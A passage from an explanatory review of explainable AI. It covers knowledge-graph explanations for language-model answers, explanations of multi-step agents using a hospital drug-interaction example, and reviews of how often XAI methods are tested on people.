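| Qwen3 8B | 55% | 70% |

On at least 15% of the questions, Qwen3 wrote the right answer but the path ended in the wrong place. Those answers may have come from the model's training or from elsewhere in the retrieved facts. In either case, showing the path as the explanation would be misleading.

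Liu and colleagues try to measure this. They give an answer 1 point if it comes entirely from running a query on the graph, 0.5 if the language model has to filter the results, and 0 if it comes from the model's memory. The average is the knowledge-grounded rate. With GPT-4.1 mini on a set of complex questions, two earlier graph-exploring systems, ToG and PoG, scored 30% and 37%. Liu and colleagues' own system scored 69%, because it also uses the graph to check conditions. For a question about American directors, for instance, it looks up each director's nationality instead of relying on the model to recall that Tom Hooper is British.

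This rate is based on the route each answer took, which is easier to establish than what influenced a model internally. *KG-TRACES* (2025) instead has the model label each reasoning step as coming from the graph or as inferred. A second language model then checks whether the supplied paths support each step. This check can catch a false label, but a step the paths support could still have come from the first model's memory.

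### Agents that act in many steps

An AI agent chooses a series of actions, such as searching a database or changing a booking, and uses the result of each to decide on the next. Feature attribution is a poor fit for this because it explains one output from one input, while an agent's later inputs depend on its earlier actions. Suppose a hospital agent has to check whether a patient can take fluconazole:

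| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the patient's drug list | warfarin, metformin |
| 2 | Note which drugs to check | metformin |
| 3 | Search the graph for a path from fluconazole to metformin | none |
| 4 | Write the report | no interaction found |

Feature attribution for the final report might give the highest score to the word "none" from step 3. The score would be accurate but unhelpful, because the mistake happened at step 2, when warfarin disappeared from the list. A record of the steps shows that error immediately.

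Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, compared the two kinds of explanation. SHAP and LIME worked reasonably well for simple models that sorted job advertisements. The ranking of important words stayed similar when the researchers slightly changed the text, with a correlation of 0.86 for the better model. They then studied agents built on two 2025 models, using o4-mini for 50 airline customer-service tasks and GPT-4.1 for 33 web tasks. GPT-5 checked the record of each run for six kinds of fault, without being told whether the run had succeeded.

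In the airline tasks, the fault most associated with failure was losing track of the situation, much like the missing warfarin example. It appeared in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with this fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the others. Chaduvula and colleagues call this a 49% reduction, which is the relative difference; the absolute difference is 36 percentage points. The percentages imply that only 16 runs had the fault. They also fit a total of 31 successful runs, although the paper reports 28 elsewhere. By the paper's count, the web agent succeeded only twice, which is too few to compare its successes with its failures.

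The researchers also used SHAP on a small model that predicted success from the six faults. SHAP showed which faults mattered across all the runs, but not where a particular run went wrong. This supports their argument, though they did not try feature attribution on individual steps, where it might help explain why an agent chose one action over another. They also did not check GPT-5's judgements against those of people.

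They recommend combining a readable explanation, the evidence behind it (such as the agent's searches and their results), and a check on its reliability (such as replaying the run). For an agent that uses a knowledge graph, the evidence would include the triples it retrieved at each step.

A record shows what the agent did but not necessarily why. If the agent wrote "metformin is the only relevant drug" at step 2, that sentence may or may not have influenced its report. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes how to test this by replacing one reasoning step with a contradictory one and letting the agent continue. In the hospital example, a tester could replace the sentence with "warfarin is also relevant". If the agent then searched for warfarin and reported the danger, the original sentence probably mattered. If it still reported no interaction, something else probably caused it to miss the danger.

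## How often each approach is used and how it is evaluated

Many researchers only show a few explanations that look sensible, which is much easier than changing a step of an agent's reasoning and watching what happens. Reviews of medical AI find that researchers mostly explain models after training. Estimates of the share of papers that test explanations on people range from 0.7% to 59%, largely because the reviewers counted different papers and looked for the tests in different ways.

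### Which methods researchers use

Prentzas, Kakas and Pattichis (2023), in *Explainable AI applications in the Medical Domain*, reviewed 198 journal articles published up to October 2022. They describe the usual three stages but count the articles by type of technique:

| Type of technique | Share of articles | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Model-agnostic, such as SHAP or LIME | 41% | post-hoc |
| Made for deep neural networks | 41% | mostly post-hoc, some ante-hoc |
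| Interpretable model | 14% | ante-hoc |
| Hybrid | 4% | varies |

Between about 62% and 82% of the articles used post-hoc methods, not counting the hybrids. The upper figure is the sum of the first two rows, but the second row includes attention, which is part of the network, as well as heat maps produced after training. Most techniques in that row score the inputs of a trained network, so more than half of its 41% is post-hoc. The lower figure therefore counts only half of that row.

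SHAP makes up about 70% of the model-agnostic group and LIME 22%, or roughly 29% and 9% of all the articles. Three quarters of the articles explained a deep neural network. Another 18% started from an interpretable model, but only 14% relied on reading the model itself for the explanation. Some researchers ran SHAP on models that were already interpretable.

*Tertiary Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers more ground but does not report what share of studies uses each approach. It summarises 40 systematic reviews in grids that show whether earlier reviews mention a combination, such as decision trees used to explain neural networks, so a combination with one paper looks the same as one with a thousand. The grids show 14 gaps, but a gap does not mean that nobody has tried the combination. While revising the paper, its authors found that an existing study had filled one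 gap by using heat maps with groups of decision trees. They call LIME and SHAP two of the most popular methods and suggest measuring the volume of research as a next step.

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) analysed 312 papers that introduced a new explanation method at one of 12 major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Most of the methods explained single predictions, and the most common type of explanation was feature importance, which LIME and SHAP produce. In pathology, Innani and colleagues still found mostly post-hoc, local methods in 2026.

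### Why the shares differ

A review's search terms affect how often each approach appears in its results. Prentzas and colleagues required a word beginning with "explainab" in the title or keywords. This would exclude an article that described its risk score only as "interpretable", so it probably lowers the share of interpretable models in their review. Nauta and colleagues also searched titles for words beginning with "interpret".

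The choice of method also depends on the type of data. In the medical review, researchers working with images usually combined a deep network with a technique designed for such networks, while those working with patient records tended to choose either a model-agnostic technique or an interpretable model. Innani and colleagues note that in pathology, some methods that mask random parts of the input need thousands of runs for one tissue slide. Methods that use the network's gradients avoid most of that work. A review with many imaging studies will therefore contain more model-specific methods than one about loan applications.

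Established techniques also appear more often in reviews of applications, because a hospital team can run SHAP from a software library, while a conference paper usually has to offer something new. SHAP could therefore dominate medical practice and still account for few of the new methods in Nauta and colleagues' sample.

The medical figures are also becoming outdated. Prentzas and colleagues' search returned nearly as many results for 2022 as for all earlier years combined, and they kept only the high-impact papers from 2022. Their sample ends just before chatbots based on large language models became popular, so we can learn little from it about explanations that such models write themselves.

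### Why pre-model methods are missing

The medical review by Prentzas and colleagues contains no pre-model methods because it included only articles whose explanation technique acted during model building or afterwards. Rajabi and Etminani put 60% of their knowledge-graph studies in the pre-model category, but this does not conflict with the medical review because they counted where the graph entered the system.

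Other reviews exclude pre-model methods by definition. Nauta and colleagues included only methods "for explaining a machine learning model", which rules out plots of the training data. *Tertiary Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* covers only intrinsic and post-hoc methods. It mentions MMD-critic, which Kim and Doshi-Velez used as an example of work before training, but presents it as a way to show which examples a model treats as similar.

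Pre-model methods are also hard to count. Almost every machine learning paper involves describing or cleaning data, but few authors would call this explainable AI. A reviewer who counted all such work would find pre-model methods in nearly every paper, while one who searched for "explainable" would find very few. A low count is therefore poor evidence that developers neglect their data.

### Three levels of evaluation

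In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed a widely used way to classify tests of explanations. It has three levels, which the drug-warning model can illustrate:

- Application-grounded evaluation involves experts doing real work. Pharmacists could review actual prescriptions with and without the path through CYP2C9, while researchers count the dangerous combinations they miss.
- Human-grounded evaluation gives lay people a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. Students could read an explanation and predict whether the model would still issue a warning for a lower dose.
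- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers could count the triples in the path, or delete one and measure how much the risk score changes.

The volunteers who read the loan and heart-disease trees took part in a human-grounded evaluation. The test of Doctor XAI falls between the first two levels, because the participants were health workers but not treating the patients.

Functionally grounded tests can be a better choice than tests with experts, because they are cheaper and suit methods that are too immature for a hospital. But Doshi-Velez and Kim thought they worked best once user studies had shown that people could understand the type of model in question. Some researchers whom Nauta and colleagues cite object that user studies are hard to replicate and favour simple explanations that match people's expectations, even when others are more faithful.

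Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that experts cannot solve this problem just by looking more closely. Functionally grounded tests can help assess faithfulness, but they cannot show whether the explanation would help the pharmacist choose a safer dose.

### What researchers tested up to 2020

*Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 62 papers from 2008 to 2018 about robots and software agents that explain their actions. Of these papers, 59% included user studies, often with fairly simple scenarios. Algorithmic measures were used in 9%, and 32% had no evaluation.

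Nauta and colleagues found that 33% of the 312 papers on new methods offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning examples that looked reasonable. 58% of the papers included a quantitative evaluation and 22% included a user study, with some using both. Domain experts took part in 23% of the user studies, which is about 16 papers, or 5% of the 312.

Later papers do not always report these figures correctly. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024) describes the 59% as informal user studies and the 9% as thorough evaluations with well-defined metrics. The original calls the 9% algorithmic evaluations and does not describe the user studies as informal. The overview also presents the 23% as a share of all the research, which makes tests with experts look more than four times as common as they were.

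Nauta and colleagues found that the share of papers with quantitative tests rose slightly over time and the share with only anecdotes fell, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Most papers with quantitative tests measured only one or two of the 12 properties the review distinguishes. When they measured just one, it was often coherence, or agreement with what people already know or believe. Correctness, the review's term for faithfulness, was a less common target.

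Their scheme also counts comparing two explanation methods as a test of coherence. One study in the medical review ran LIME and SHAP on a model of breast cancer survival, trained on data from 46,284 patients, and reported 95% consistency between the two methods. This is somewhat reassuring, although two methods can agree because they make the same mistake.

### Tests without people

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, brought together functionally grounded tests from 362 publications. They found more than 400 measures and combined them into 41 groups. These are the five largest:

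| Type of test | Publications | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the explanation with a known or expected answer | 119 | plausibility and faithfulness |
| Change the inputs that the explanation marks as important | 75 | faithfulness |
| Measure the explanation's size | 51 | brevity |
| Compare a surrogate's outputs with the model's | 34 | fidelity |
| Measure the computing time | 34 | efficiency |

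Each number is how many publications proposed a version of the test, not how many researchers used it. Eight of the 41 groups have only one publication. Faithfulness receives the most attention, with 18 groups aimed at it directly and three more in part. Few of the measures come with a threshold for a good explanation, so a developer may not know whether a score of 0.7 is good.

The largest group combines two different tests. The first mainly measures plausibility. People mark the correct explanation, for example by drawing a box around a tumour, and researchers check whether the heat map falls inside it.

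In the second, researchers create data from a known rule. For example, they could generate artificial prescriptions in which only a CYP2C9 inhibitor triggers a warning, train a model on them and check whether the explanation identifies the inhibitor. This is better evidence of faithfulness if the model learned the rule. Nauta and colleagues recommend checking that it did, for example by reporting that its accuracy is almost perfect. Even then, the model could have instead used a feature that always appears alongside the inhibitor.

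Another test replaces a trained model's parameters with random numbers. If the explanation stays the same, it can't have depended on what the model learned. Researchers introduced this test after noticing that some heat maps resembled the output of a program that only finds the edges in a picture. The test would also detect a program that chooses a path from a knowledge graph using only the model's warning. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because an explanation can change with the model and still describe it wrongly. Dembinsky and colleagues found only five publications that proposed a version of this test.

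Methods for testing written explanations are much less developed. The literature directly supports using only two of the 41 groups on natural-language explanations, although Dembinsky and colleagues think 15 more could be adapted. This gap is considerable because language models can now produce such explanations for almost any answer.

### Fewer than 1% or about a fifth

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, began with a much larger set of 18,254 papers on explainable, interpretable or transparent AI in the Scopus database. Searching titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human feedback" left 253. Three people read each of these. They judged 16 off topic and found a test with people in 128, or 0.7% of the original total.

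This figure is almost certainly too low. It is correct only if none of the other 18,001 papers tested an explanation on people, and the team did not read those papers. The published search terms pair words like "user" with "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but not with "study", so the search would miss an abstract that mentioned only "a user study with 63 participants".

Suh and colleagues respond to such doubts by noting that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. But their method doesn't rule out a larger error, and the 22% in Nauta and colleagues' review is about 30 times the share they reported. Reading a random sample of 200 excluded papers would give a much better estimate. If 20 of them contained a test with people, the true share among the excluded papers would probably be between about 6% and 14%.

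| Review | Papers counted | How the reviewers found user studies | Share with a user study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anjomshoae and colleagues | 62 on agents and robots that explain themselves | reading the papers | 59% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 introducing a method at major conferences | reading the main text | 22% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 on explainable or transparent AI | searching titles and abstracts, then reading 253 papers | 0.7% |

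Much of the remaining difference comes from the type of paper included. Anjomshoae and colleagues included only agents that communicate an explanation explicitly, and many of the papers came from human-robot interaction research, where user studies are a natural choice. Suh and colleagues' collection is much broader. It can include papers that apply an existing technique to new data, and researchers who do this may see no need to test the technique again.

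Nauta and colleagues' 22% is the most useful figure for new methods at leading conferences, although its data end in 2020. None of the three percentages is a reliable estimate for XAI as a whole. The robotics review's 32% is the share with no evaluation, while Nauta and colleagues' 33% is the share with only anecdotes, so the two figures measure different things.

Suh and colleagues' more reliable result comes from reading all 237 relevant papers whose titles or abstracts suggested that people had been involved. Of these, 46% had no human test of the explanation method. Some authors argued that their model was explainable by design and needed no test. Others had trained a system on data from people or compared its output with human labels, without asking anyone to use the explanations.

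### The quality of the user studies

A user study can also be too weak to show much. Of the 128 papers with a human test, 13 did not report how many people took part. In some tests, participants said only whether they thought something was explainable. Others compared the new explanation with one that contained grammatical errors or faulty logic, which almost any competent explanation would beat.

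*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 user studies from 100 articles. Of these studies, 81 had fewer than 100 participants each, which may be too few to detect a modest benefit, depending on the design. Only 34 studies reported participants' knowledge of AI, and 57 reported their knowledge of the subject. Domain experts took part in 35 studies, or 29%, not far from the 23% that Nauta and colleagues found in their smaller set.

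Those missing details make it hard to explain why studies disagree. A list of enzyme names might help a pharmacist and confuse a student, so a study of pharmacists and a study of students could reach opposite results and both be correct. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) finds that most studies recruit non-experts and measure expertise, if at all, by asking participants to rate themselves. It recommends repeating studies with different groups of participants.

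Realistic settings are also rare. Of the user-centred studies sampled in *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)*, only 7% focused on a practical application. Another 69% tested general concepts or designs, often with fictional tasks, and 24% developed evaluation methods. A controlled, fictional task makes it easier to identify what caused an effect, but it leaves out the interruptions, time pressure and other sources of information that a pharmacist, for example, has at work. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025), a review of 65 user studies, concludes that evaluation is still too technical and pays too little attention to users' needs.

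In medicine, Prentzas and colleagues examined ten articles in which one to 21 experts had helped design or evaluate the system. Doctors had contributed to the design in three of the ten. None of the systems in the full review of 198 studies was in routine clinical use. The review describes the involvement of doctors as "30% met" relative to all the studies it included, but that percentage seems to come from the three in ten, and the ten were selected because experts took part. Out of all 198 studies, three would be 1.5%.

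User studies have had mixed results. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an earlier survey that found inconsistent effects on trust, understanding and performance. It also describes research in which people working with an AI did better than the AI alone, but individual explanations did not help significantly more than the model's confidence score. A study that compares an explanation with no information could miss this. For the drug-warning model, a fairer test would give one group of pharmacists the path and another group the model's estimated probability of harm.

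Some medical experts consider explanations less important than evidence that predictions are good. Innani and colleagues describe a panel of 37 experts on AI-based tests for cancer. The panel considered performance and reliable results in new settings essential. It recommended explainability but did not consider it essential.

### Figures for knowledge graphs

None of these general reviews gives separate figures for knowledge-graph explanations. Prentzas and colleagues mention knowledge graphs as one of several hybrid approaches, which together make up only 4% of their sample, or about eight articles. Nauta and colleagues group knowledge graphs with other kinds of graph, as does *Tertiary Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Dembinsky and colleagues have no category for graphs, so a test of a graph path might appear under feature attribution or examples, depending on how its authors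 describe it.

Rajabi and Etminani did not record tests of the explanations either. The closest figure comes from Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl's review of explanations for building knowledge graphs, where 69% of the papers had no evaluation or only a few examples. This is about twice the share with only anecdotal evidence in Nauta and colleagues' review, but the two samples are hard to compare because Nauta and colleagues looked only at major conferences and most of the graph papers were about link prediction. The 69% therefore cannot be generalized to systems that use a finished graph to explain a drug warning or a diagnosis.
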